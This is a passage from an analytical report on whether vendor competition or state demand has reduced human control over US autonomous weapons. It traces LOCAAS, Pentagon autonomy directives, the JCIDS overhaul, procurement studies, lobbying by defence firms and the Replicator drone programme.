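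Air defences may have made people used to weak human control. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that at high speed an operator's approval becomes a brief chance to veto, and that this came to seem appropriate without any public debate. In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, destroying a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three airmen. The crews or their equipment had mistaken the aircraft for missiles. But a government can require more control over the same equipment. Lord Astor told the British Parliament in 2014 that in UK operations a person had to authorise every weapon release, even with Phalanx.

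### A cheap weapon that searched by itself

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is a better test because it was meant for attack, so it didn't need autonomy to keep up with incoming missiles. The US Air Force's Wright Laboratory was developing the 45-kilogram winged munition in the 1990s, with a laser radar, target-recognition software and a target price of $30,000, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The powered version could search 33 square nautical miles (about 113 square kilometres), according to the Federation of American Scientists. Today people would call it an attritable area-search weapon, and the seller might well be a startup.

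In one trial a small civilian aircraft released an unarmed LOCAAS 1.8 kilometres from a group of targets. The weapon picked out a Scud missile launcher from among tanks, Warwick reported, and its maker, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit. The company then won the contest to demonstrate the powered version, according to Aviation Week's *Lockheed Martin wins LOCAAS competition*. The Air Force laboratory awarded it $32.9 million in December 1998 under an "other transaction" agreement, the flexible kind of contract that Schwarz now criticises in the Pentagon's dealings with startups.

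The last major trial moved toward more human control. In October 2005 Lockheed Martin tested LOCAAS with an operator in the loop and redirected the weapon in flight, according to Aerospace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005). The Air Force supplied the operator, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This was a test of a data link, so it doesn't establish that officials were uneasy about letting the weapon choose. The programme was eventually cancelled, according to Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*.

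About twenty years before Anduril existed, a government laboratory wanted a cheap weapon that could search a large area and choose its own target, but it didn't get one into service. A weaker version of the supplier-push explanation is therefore still possible, in which the military already wanted such weapons and startups later made them practical to buy.

### The Air Force's plan of 2009

In 2009 the ambition became an official plan. The Air Force's task force on unmanned aircraft wrote the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), and the service's civilian secretary and chief of staff approved it that June, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The plan contains this prediction: "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'".

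The planners' main reason was speed. They expected computers to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to micro- or nanoseconds, and they thought the Air Force needed faster decisions to counter adversaries who were automating their own drones. They also hoped to save on staff, estimating that the Air Force would need up to 40% fewer operators for flights to and from the combat area if one operator could manage several aircraft.

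Under the plan, however, political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. The planners wanted that discussion soon, so that policy would guide the technology. They also wanted people to be able to override a weapon or change its level of autonomy during a mission. They expected full autonomy sometime between 2025 and 2047.

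General Atomics, which made the Predator and Reaper, and Northrop Grumman, which made the Global Hawk, were among the main drone suppliers at the time. The planners complained that most drones had been "funded before needs were defined", and that the military bought small ones immediately after seeing them demonstrated. The supplier-push explanation predicts this order of events. But the habit began with a Pentagon scheme for demonstrating new technology, so the government had helped create it. Such early purchases also didn't necessarily reduce human control over force. The hand-launched Wasp III, for example, carried a camera for reconnaissance.

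The Air Force also wanted more competition. Its planners thought proprietary systems delayed the innovation that autonomy required, because a manufacturer might struggle to change its operating system while meeting the programme's performance requirements. They proposed standard connections between aircraft, control stations and payloads so that other companies could supply parts. The Air Force wanted this competition in order to advance autonomy, though an outsider who later saw companies competing to offer more of it might conclude that they had pushed the Air Force toward it.

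### Caution in 2012, China from 2014

In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The Pentagon issued the autonomy directive on 21 November that year. According to FAS, its stated purpose was to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It listed dangers such as coding errors, jamming and failures in how people and machines work together. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons but added a senior review. Neither Anduril nor Shield AI existed yet, and large contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman dominated the business.

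American officials grew more concerned about China as its military spending rose relative to that of the US. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) traces this change through military budgets and official statements. In the 1990s the US spent about thirteen times as much as China on its military, and many American officials hoped to bring a rising China into a US-led order. The ratio fell to about seven in 2010 and 3.7 in 2015. Officials began to compare the rivalry to the Cold War and to warn of another "Sputnik moment". China's published goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 added to their alarm.

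In November 2014, US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative, which led to the Third Offset Strategy. The name refers to two Cold War efforts to offset Soviet military strength with better technology. This time the Pentagon hoped to use autonomy, among other technologies, to preserve its lead over China and Russia. Johansen and Kruck report that the Pentagon's internal research agencies received most of the additional research money, and that the armed services' budgets for autonomy research rose significantly.

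Commercial technology companies also gained influence in these years. The Pentagon opened what became the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015. A year later it set up the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body first chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company. From then on, the order of events is less useful as evidence, because the perceived threat and the companies' influence grew at the same time.

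Anduril and other venture-backed companies were already in the market when the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, on 25 January 2023. Officials cited advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. One official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". The Pentagon also has to reissue its directives periodically, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The revision clarified which weapons need senior review and required those that use AI to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. It kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Seven months later Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had presented the new directive,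 announced Replicator.

The 2023 directive did not call for less human judgment than the 2012 one, which suggests that competition from startups had not been weakening official policy. This is only modest evidence against the supplier-push explanation, because that explanation is mainly about requirements and doctrine. The 2012 directive also already allowed autonomous weapons, so companies had little reason to lobby against its standard.

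### What theories of military change predict

Three older books on military change suggest different answers to who starts a shift toward autonomy. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, argues that armed forces left to themselves tend to resist change. When a threat grows, civilian leaders pay closer attention and may force a new doctrine on the military, sometimes with the help of dissenting officers. The Third Offset fits this well, because civilian leaders launched it as China's military spending was catching up. The 2012 directive was also a civilian intervention, but it added safeguards, so the theory doesn't predict whether civilians will push for more or less human control.

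Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), expects peacetime innovation to start inside the services. Senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and then create careers for younger officers who practise it. The 2009 plan looks a lot like this. It criticised single-tour drone assignments, which capped most people's experience at about three years, and called for a career path that would keep them working with drones and eventually produce leaders.

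Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) comes closest to the supplier-push explanation. He argues that new American weapons usually begin at lower levels, with scientists and officers who see a technical possibility and build support for it. Senior leaders endorse the weapon later, often when a foreign threat provides a justification. Soviet innovation, by contrast, came mostly from the top. LOCAAS began in a laboratory, as Evangelista would expect, but it never got the lasting support it needed. His theory doesn't require companies to compete for sales, however, because a weapon's early supporters may work for the government.

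Evangelista's argument also makes official explanations harder to trust. If people promote a weapon first and find a threat to justify it afterwards, documents that cite China don't prove that China was the original reason for the weapon. The five-second problem with Phalanx is stronger evidence, because anyone can check the arithmetic without relying on what officials said.

### How Washington managed the companies

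Johansen and Kruck, political scientists in Munich, ask why the US government keeps changing how it manages the companies that develop military AI. Companies know more about the technology than officials do, and they tend to work best with few restrictions. But unrestricted companies may neglect what the state needs, develop things it doesn't want or let technology reach its rivals. Tighter control reduces those risks but makes the companies less useful. Because of this trade-off between competence and control, each arrangement eventually disappoints and leads to another reform.

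The government can try to keep control in four ways. In collaborative capacity-building, it pools resources with companies. In centralised capacity-building, it builds up its own laboratories and staff so it needs companies less. Soft regulation uses voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts, and hard regulation uses binding rules, monitoring and penalties. Johansen and Kruck argue that the choice depends on the pace of technological change and the strength of geopolitical rivalry. Rapid change makes officials want to leave companies free, while strong rivalry makes them want control. When change is rapid and rivalry is strong, officials use companies heavily and regulate them strictly.

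| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main way of managing companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | Joint research funded by DARPA; LOCAAS |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | Prize contests for driverless vehicles; companies' own AI principles |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building | Third Offset; a joint Pentagon centre for AI |
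| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Limits on chip exports; a vetted list of drones |

They test the theory by process tracing, which means following decisions through documents to see whether the supposed cause appears in officials' reasoning. They judge rivalry by military spending and statements about China, and technological change by patents, computing power and reports of breakthroughs. The average yearly number of AI patents worldwide almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, stayed level for much of the mid to late 2010s, and rose by 62.7% from 2021 to 2022. Policy changes match these trends better than they match changes of government. Soft regulation continued from George W. Bush, a Republican, into Barack Obama's first term, and centralised capacity-building peaked under Donald Trump, whose party usually prefers to leave things to the market.

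The theory fits neatly, but it rests on little evidence. Each of the four combinations of strong and moderate drivers occurs only once, in a single country. Johansen and Kruck also discuss the autonomy directive as part of the centralising period, although its first version came out in 2012, when, by their own dating, soft regulation still prevailed.

More importantly, they are about the state's control over companies, not a person's control over a weapon, and one can increase while the other decreases. A government with complete control over its suppliers could order drones that choose their own targets, and a lightly regulated company could sell one that requires human approval for every strike. A ban on exporting chips to China doesn't affect who approves an American strike, so hard regulation in the early 2020s doesn't mean that operators had more time to decide.

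Johansen and Kruck report that officials justified the Third Offset and its research spending by pointing to rivalry with China, which supports the state-demand explanation. But the perceived threat from China can't explain everything. The US drone arsenal grew forty-fold between 2002 and 2010, and Johansen and Kruck report that these remotely controlled aircraft raised interest in "taking the human out of the loop". At the time, American officials saw China mainly as an economic competitor, so the interest seems to have come from having the drones, and probably from the wars in which the US was using them.

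### Established contractors competed too

A supporter of the supplier-push explanation could object that commercial pressure existed before the startups. Lockheed Martin had to win a competition for LOCAAS, and the large contractors lobbied Congress and the Pentagon long before venture capital firms took an interest in weapons. Evidence from this period can show that startups weren't necessary for the shift toward autonomy, but it can't rule out that competition between vendors was.

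The Army's Future Combat Systems programme supports the objection. It was supposed to connect crewed and uncrewed vehicles in a single network, and Boeing, the main contractor, worked with the Army almost as a partner. According to Johansen and Kruck, a RAND Corporation evaluation found that the requirements were unrealistic and depended on "significant leaps in technology". Critics also said the government lacked the skilled staff to oversee such an arrangement. An established contractor could evidently gain great influence without venture capital. But the Army eventually cancelled the programme, and these criticisms were about poor management and oversight, not about removing people from decisions to fire.

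The Navy's UCLASS drone is evidence against the objection. The Navy first planned a semi-autonomous combat aircraft that could carry large payloads, then changed the requirements several times and reduced the aircraft's ability to strike. Suppliers complained that they had already invested heavily, but the Navy went ahead and ended up with a drone that refuels crewed fighters. If suppliers had controlled the requirements, they would presumably have kept the combat aircraft they had invested in.

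Johansen and Kruck also consider the explanation that governments tighten control to help domestic companies that are falling behind foreign competitors. They reject it because American companies stayed ahead while policy kept changing, and because export limits hurt some of those companies. These are reasonable objections to a claim about protectionism, but they don't rule out the supplier-push explanation.

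The objection is weakest for air defence, because a ship with five seconds to stop a missile needs automatic fire however many companies could supply it. It is stronger for weapons that search for targets, because a commander can often wait for a person to decide. Someone therefore has to persuade the military that the time or staff saved is worth the loss of control. In the 1990s, that person could have been a laboratory scientist, an Air Force officer or a Lockheed Martin salesman. Official plans and contract announcements rarely record such conversations.

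## How much say do vendors have over what militaries ask for?

Official records rarely show who persuaded an officer to want a weapon. The rules for writing requirements do show when the military hears from companies, and in the US this now happens earlier than it used to.

### The classic route

From 2003 until 2025 the Pentagon decided which new weapons it needed mainly through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Congressional Research Service describes a series of documents that gradually narrowed the choice:

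1. An armed service or agency, called the sponsor, assessed what US forces had to be able to do under the national defence strategy. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, then judged whether there was a gap.
2. The sponsor described the gap in an Initial Capabilities Document and listed ways to close it. These could include new tactics or doctrine as well as new equipment.
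3. If the answer was equipment, the sponsor wrote a Capability Development Document, which set specific measures of performance.
4. Other services and Pentagon offices commented on the drafts, and the council had to approve them before they went forward to the people who buy weapons.

Suppose the gap is that a brigade can't hit moving tanks when the enemy jams its radios. The sponsor's list of options might include tougher radios, drones with terminal guidance and drones that search an area by themselves. If the sponsor chooses drones, the next document might call for a certain range and hit rate, and one operator for every ten drones. These requirements don't specify who approves a strike, but an operator with ten drones may not have time to approve each strike properly.

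A vendor's demonstration could get area search added to the list or supply the figure for the hit rate. But vendors had no formal vote, and many other people could object. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that the process was slow and responded to reported gaps instead of looking for opportunities. Some also thought it encouraged sponsors to start with a capability in mind and work backwards from it, so the product could come before the requirement even under the old rules.

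### Pitching an answer to a problem

Newer procurement routes let companies propose the solution openly. According to *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, the Pentagon starts a commercial solutions opening by describing a problem, and companies pitch answers in white papers, slides and video demonstrations. Officials judge the pitches on their merits, without formal criteria set in advance, and can choose several.

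The Defense Innovation Unit combined these openings with "other transaction" agreements, which NASA first used in the 1950s. Almost everything in them is negotiable, including who owns the intellectual property. They became much more valuable to companies after Congress, in the defence authorisation act for 2016, let the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production. The original pitching contest counts as the competition, so the company doesn't have to compete again.

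In the tank example, the Pentagon could ask only for a way to stop tanks despite jamming. One company offers terminal guidance and another offers area search. If officials pick area search because it did better in the demonstration, software will choose the targets even though the Pentagon never asked for that, and the vendor's prototype will in effect have become the specification. But officials will still have chosen between the two offers, and the autonomy directive would still require senior officials to review the weapon.

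Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to government auditors' figures quoted in *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Most of the money went to large, established contractors, which often qualify because the law defines a "nontraditional" contractor broadly. Agreements that took a prototype into production came to about $2.2 billion in 2024, according to the Bulletin. These agreements give vendors a way to turn their own ideas into large orders, but most of the spending so far has been on earlier stages.

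Technology companies wanted more of these agreements. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable using them, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025. That year Hegseth made them, along with commercial solutions openings, the default way to buy software. This seems to be what the vendors had asked for, but officials had also wanted something similar for a long time. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, complained in 2001 that regulations were driving businesses away, and one of his successors, Ash Carter, went to Stanford in 2015 to announce the Defense Innovation Unit and win back Silicon Valley.

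### The overhaul of 2025

In August 2025 Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to JCIDS (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*, 2025). The order returned the job of setting requirements to the individual services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. In November the Pentagon issued a fuller version, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Department of War, 2025).

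Under the new system, the council of senior officers ranks the military's most important operational problems each year and no longer approves most of the services' requirements. A new office then gives companies a suitable version of each problem, runs experiments with their products and uses the results to "refine capability requirements". Solutions that work can get money from a special reserve. The new system took effect on 15 January 2026, according to the Military Health System Research Symposium's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*.

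This gives vendors an official chance to influence a requirement before it is final. The memo also instructs the services to review their procedures so that they consult industry earlier and can buy an existing product before building a new one. Procurement officials are to get more freedom to make "performance trades", accepting less of one quality to get a weapon faster or cheaper or to use a recent technology. If a requirement gives an operator 30 seconds to examine each target, an official might accept less time in order to get the weapon sooner. That would be harder if a rule outside the requirement fixed the time at 30 seconds.

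The memo was plainly written with delay in mind, and it doesn't mention autonomous weapons or human approval. The accompanying acquisition strategy makes "speed to capability" the guiding principle, according to Holland & Knight (2025). One service official told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon could now go much faster, but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

Sankar welcomed the end of JCIDS and credited two policy analysts, Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt, whose advice in February 2025 had been to "Burn it down". But many people besides vendors wanted change. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to streamline its requirements process in the defence authorisation act for 2024. According to RAND's *Modernizing the Department of Defense Requirements Process*, the team that worked on the response included industry, the services, the combatant commands, academics and intelligence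 officials. It found a clear consensus that JCIDS needed modernising.

### When the Air Force let companies choose the topic

It is normally hard to test whether listening to companies changes what a military buys, because a company with good ideas would probably win contracts anyway. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying a US Air Force programme that gives small research awards to small businesses.

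The Air Force traditionally specified each topic in detail, for example a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal in both kinds of competition, and awards went to the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. A company just above the cutoff is probably very similar to one just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues used this comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, to study 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. They followed the companies until January 2023.

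| Outcome after the award | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | Down 8.6 points, but not statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 points | Down, with weak statistical significance |
| Further awards from the same kind of research programme | No effect | Up, with weak statistical significance |

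Among companies near the cutoff, winning an open award led about 11 more in every 100 to get a later military contract. That is a large effect, since only about one in six companies in the whole sample got one. The estimate is imprecise, but it stayed positive in many alternative tests. The effect is also surprising because an open award was worth only about $50,000, compared with about $150,000 for a specified one.

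The open competitions attracted younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues checked whether this explained the result, and it didn't seem to. Among 507 companies that had applied for a specified topic before they tried an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the specified competitions, looser topics also produced more patents than tighter ones. Howell and colleagues conclude that companies showed the military useful technologies it hadn't known about or hadn't known how to use.

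The study by Howell and colleagues is the best evidence that vendors' own proposals can change what the military buys, as the supplier-push explanation requires. But it leaves most of that explanation untested. The awards were small, unclassified and early-stage. The researchers matched awards to later contracts by company name, so a contract could count even if it was for a different technology. They also counted contracts for rocket launches the same way as contracts for weapons, and they didn't record who approves an attack.

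The study also measures openness more than competition. Winning had about the same effect whether a topic drew many applicants or few, although the number of applicants for a small grant may not reflect competition for a large weapons contract. The government chose that openness. The Air Force designed the programme, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon that makes these awards to hold open competitions too. One of the study's authors worked for the Air Force, and another became an unpaid Pentagon adviser to do the research.

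Anduril won one of the open awards in 2019. Howell and colleagues call this its first contract with the US government, but Toh and Ayoub date its work on border surveillance for the Department of Homeland Security to 2018. By the end of 2023 the company had at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command. In 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters, over Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

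### Lobbying and contracts

The Bulletin examined nine AI companies that either had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that did. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in ten years. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. In the last fiscal year, the Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion for work with the nine companies.

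The established contractors still spend more on lobbying than the newcomers and sell far more. Toh and Ayoub give figures for two of the largest contractors and the two best-known newcomers. The last column shows each company's lobbying spending divided by its defence revenue.

| Company | Defence contract revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
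| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX (formerly Raytheon) | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

Relative to its defence sales, Palantir spent about 32 times as much on lobbying as Lockheed Martin. The comparison is a bit unfair to Palantir, which also sells to civilian agencies and lobbies on other matters such as AI regulation. A growing company also lobbies for contracts it doesn't have yet. Anduril's defence revenue was only $27 million in 2019, and Palantir's was $15 million in 2011. But if lobbying money brings influence over weapons policy, Lockheed Martin and RTX can still spend more, and they were lobbying long before the startups arrived.

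Palantir's spending rose from just over $1 million in 2016 to almost $5.8 million in 2024, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation*. In the last quarter of 2023, the company spent more than Northrop Grumman. The lower figure for 2025 suggests a decline, unless the two organisations counted differently.

### Hiring and government posts

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, also lists people who have moved between Palantir and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office or closely related jobs. Greg Little, one of the first officials to run the office, joined Palantir in 2023. David Spirk, who had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and helped create the office, joined in 2022. Others moved in the opposite direction. Joseph Larson went from Palantir to Project Maven, then to Anduril, back to the Pentagon,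 and back to Anduril in 2024.

People who move between government and companies know which problems worry officials and how to describe a product as the answer. They may also bring useful technical knowledge into government, which otherwise struggles to judge companies' claims. The Tech Transparency Project shows where these people worked, which is weaker evidence of influence than a record of what they changed.

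The second Trump administration has given industry figures more direct access. Michael Obadal, formerly of Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in 2025 and promised to stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. Sankar and three other technology executives became part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise on AI, although the Army says they have no role in its contracts. The Bulletin reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sits on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board. Feinberg, the deputy secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. His office can affect human control as well as purchasing, because he can waive the senior review required by the autonomy directive.

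### Anduril's agreement with the Army

In March 2026 the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over five to ten years. *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026) explains that this figure is a ceiling and the Army doesn't have to spend it. The agreement combined about 120 to 130 existing orders and made new ones faster to place. The first new order was worth $87 million, less than half a percent of the ceiling. Palantir had signed a similar agreement in 2025, with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years.

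An agreement like this could give Anduril more say over later requirements. An Army officer with an urgent problem can order from Anduril quickly, whereas a competitor might need a new contract, so the officer has a reason to describe the problem in a way that Anduril's products can solve. The orders have fixed prices, so Anduril pays if the work costs more than expected. This protects the Army's budget but gives the company a reason to resist features or testing that weren't in the original order. If the Army forgot to ask for an approval step, it might have to pay more to add one.

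But the agreement is mainly for defence against drones. As with Phalanx, a large order for such systems would be weak evidence about whether the Army wants software to choose which vehicles or people to attack.

### From buying weapons to deciding to fire

Vendors have asked for faster contracts, fewer regulations and larger budgets for their kind of product, and they have received much of this. None of it requires the military to give up an approval step. The Army could buy a drone in three months with almost no paperwork and still have a person approve every strike. A slow, conventional process doesn't guarantee human control either, since the Army could spend ten years writing a requirement for a drone that chooses its own targets.

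None of the contracts, lobbying records or studies described above shows that a vendor's proposal removed an approval step from a weapon. The closest example is Anduril's border towers, which took over a task that people had been doing. Border Patrol agents used to scan surveillance footage themselves. Anduril offered towers whose software detects people and objects and alerts the agents, and the government accepted. The company later used the same software platform, Lattice, in its military drones, where it helps identify and track targets. But the border towers only replaced the work of watching a screen, and they don't fire weapons.

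A convincing case would need an earlier requirement that a person approve each strike, a vendor's offer without that step, and a later requirement that followed the offer. It would also need some evidence that officials hadn't already decided to drop the step for their own reasons, such as jamming. A company boasting about autonomy and a military buying the product would not be enough. One convincing case would show only that this can happen, and it would take several to show that competition usually has this effect.

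Such a case could exist without outsiders hearing about it. The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of its other transaction agreements but doesn't publish it, and the main public database of government contracts leaves the agreements out, according to the Bulletin. The autonomy directive's senior review might have created a record of weapons that needed less human approval. But in 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through the review, Toh and Ayoub report, and in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives the directive, but that information may not reach anyone else.

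Vendors may influence human control more through testing than through the wording of requirements. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to fill in worksheets showing how they met the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. When the unit reviewed the scheme a year later, it found that companies often left out basic details about how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons.

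An operator can use judgment only if she knows roughly when the software is likely to be wrong. If the company that sells the software is also the main source of information about its mistakes, the military may keep the human approval step but lose much of its value. This can happen without the company persuading anyone to change doctrine. But it can also happen when the company has no competitors, and a military with more testers could do a lot to prevent it.

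Researchers could use some existing material to test the stronger claim that vendors' offers change who decides to fire. The abstracts of winning proposals in the Air Force programme are public, and Howell and colleagues have already used software to sort proposals by technology. Researchers could identify the companies that offered to automate target selection, see which of them won later weapons contracts, and compare what the Air Force required before and after their proposals, although the requirements would be hard to get.

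## What did Replicator and its successors change?

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials considered more than 500 companies for contracts. If competition between vendors quickly reduces human control, it had a good chance to do so under Replicator.

### An idea from inside the Pentagon

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at an industry conference. Inkstick reports that Replicator was meant to help the US overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and forces. The Pentagon planned to do this with attritable systems, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them.

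*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) describes how Replicator began. Hicks ran the programme and Aaron Sherman wrote her speeches, so they are defending their own work, but they give names and dates. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on delivering one kind of equipment quickly, as an example for everything else. They first called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". Hicks chose uncrewed systems because she thought the armed services had neglected them for years. She had watched the Navy scale back its UCLASS combat drone.

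Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had recently told Hicks how it might use such systems. They topped its list of projects for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) to speed up. Sources also told The Washington Times (2025) that officials worked out the programme's first goals with the command. The Marine Corps had reached a similar view earlier. General David Berger, its former commandant, said at an event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that his interest in autonomy dated from about 2017. He expected China to build more ships and aircraft than the US could, and he wanted machines that would let each marine cover more ground.

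Hicks's team kept the plan from industry until the speech. One venture capitalist compared the news to "a really, really strong sucker punch". Hicks hadn't chosen any systems when she gave the speech, and founders and investors spent the following months pressing for details. Some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they never learned the target number. This order of events favours the state-demand explanation.

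Companies influenced the plan indirectly. The charter of the group that oversaw Replicator set four conditions for choosing a problem to work on, and one was that "emerging commercial technology" might speed up the solution. The Pentagon's leaders therefore picked a military problem partly because companies seemed able to help with it. They also borrowed a planning method from Amazon, writing the press release before they designed the programme. DIU's director, Doug Beck, had been an executive at Apple.

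But Hicks and Sherman also describe a shortage of suppliers. The Chinese company DJI had taken most of the commercial market for small drones, and the two hoped Pentagon orders would revive American competitors. To that extent, Replicator was both a cause and a result of competition between American vendors.

### Choosing the drones, then the software

The armed services nominated systems for Replicator, the regional commands confirmed that they needed them, and DIU coordinated the work. Officials also estimated how many units each company could build and what each unit would cost, and identified existing contracts they could use. The Pentagon normally settles what it needs and chooses equipment in sequence, which takes one to two years. Replicator's staff did these steps at the same time. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023 and a second in the summer of 2024.

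The Pentagon has named only some of what it bought. The table lists the roles that former officials described at Brookings and what is known about the operator's part.

| System | Role | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | Flying munition | Operators piloted early versions until the final dive |
| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Flying munition for the Marine Corps | Marketed with an operator on the loop, but reportedly run as a semi-autonomous weapon |
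| Ghost-X (Anduril) and C-100 (PDW) | Reconnaissance | No strike to approve in this role |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Cheaper long-range strike, still in development | The former officials did not describe it |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | A new fleet for the Navy | The former officials did not describe it |

Other winners included Zone 5, L3Harris and Swarm Aero, according to The Washington Times. By November 2024 the Pentagon had given awards to more than 30 companies, and three quarters of them came from outside the traditional defence business. More than 50 others were subcontractors.

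Aditi Kumar, who was DIU's deputy director, said at Brookings that in August 2023 "we all went to hardware". Software turned out to be the harder problem, because thousands of drones are not much use to a commander who can't direct them all. Replicator's staff spent about six months collecting test and operational data scattered among Pentagon offices. They then paid for software that links drones to commanders and lets different kinds of drone work together. Kumar thought the technology became much more complicated at around 30 systems operating together.

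Buying drones in quantity creates a demand for autonomy. Suppose a force has 2,000 attack drones and each needs its own operator. Flying them all at once takes 2,000 operators. If software lets each operator direct 20 drones, it takes 100. The Pentagon set its goal of fielding thousands of drones because of China, and a military pursuing that goal will want such software whether or not a vendor recommends it.

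Vendors probably had more influence over how the software divides targeting decisions between the operator and the boats. The Navy and DIU used commercial solutions openings for the uncrewed boats and their swarm software, so companies proposed the design. One company might have the operator choose every target and let the software pick which boat attacks it, while another might have the operator mark an area and leave both choices to the software.

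### Hundreds instead of thousands

In August 2025, T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had directed Replicator until that summer, said it had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. The exact figure is secret. The Congressional Research Service cited a former official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. Hicks and Sherman say the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that it may have met its goal since.

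Hundreds of drones made a large difference to some units. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later, Switchblades and reconnaissance drones were among its deadliest equipment. The brigade's staff then spent about an hour telling Replicator's office what still needed fixing.

Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025), in *Is Replicator Replicable?*, interviewed 29 people in Congress, the Pentagon, industry and universities about what had helped and hindered the programme. They identify four challenges:

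- moving money that Congress had approved for other purposes;
- resistance and poor coordination among the services;
- maintaining the hardware and software;
- finding enough test facilities, ranges and simulators.

The study credits five things for the progress Replicator made: the personal involvement of senior leaders, simpler requirements, a narrow choice of what to buy, flexible budgeting and contracts, and more tolerance of risk. It expressly leaves out the wider risks of autonomous weapons, which is reasonable for a study of procurement, but two of its findings matter for human control. The military finds out what a weapon will attack by mistake mainly by testing it, so a shortage of test ranges is worrying when combined with a greater tolerance of risk. However, a programme can tolerate the risk that a drone arrives late or breaks down without tolerating the risk that it hits the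 wrong vehicle.

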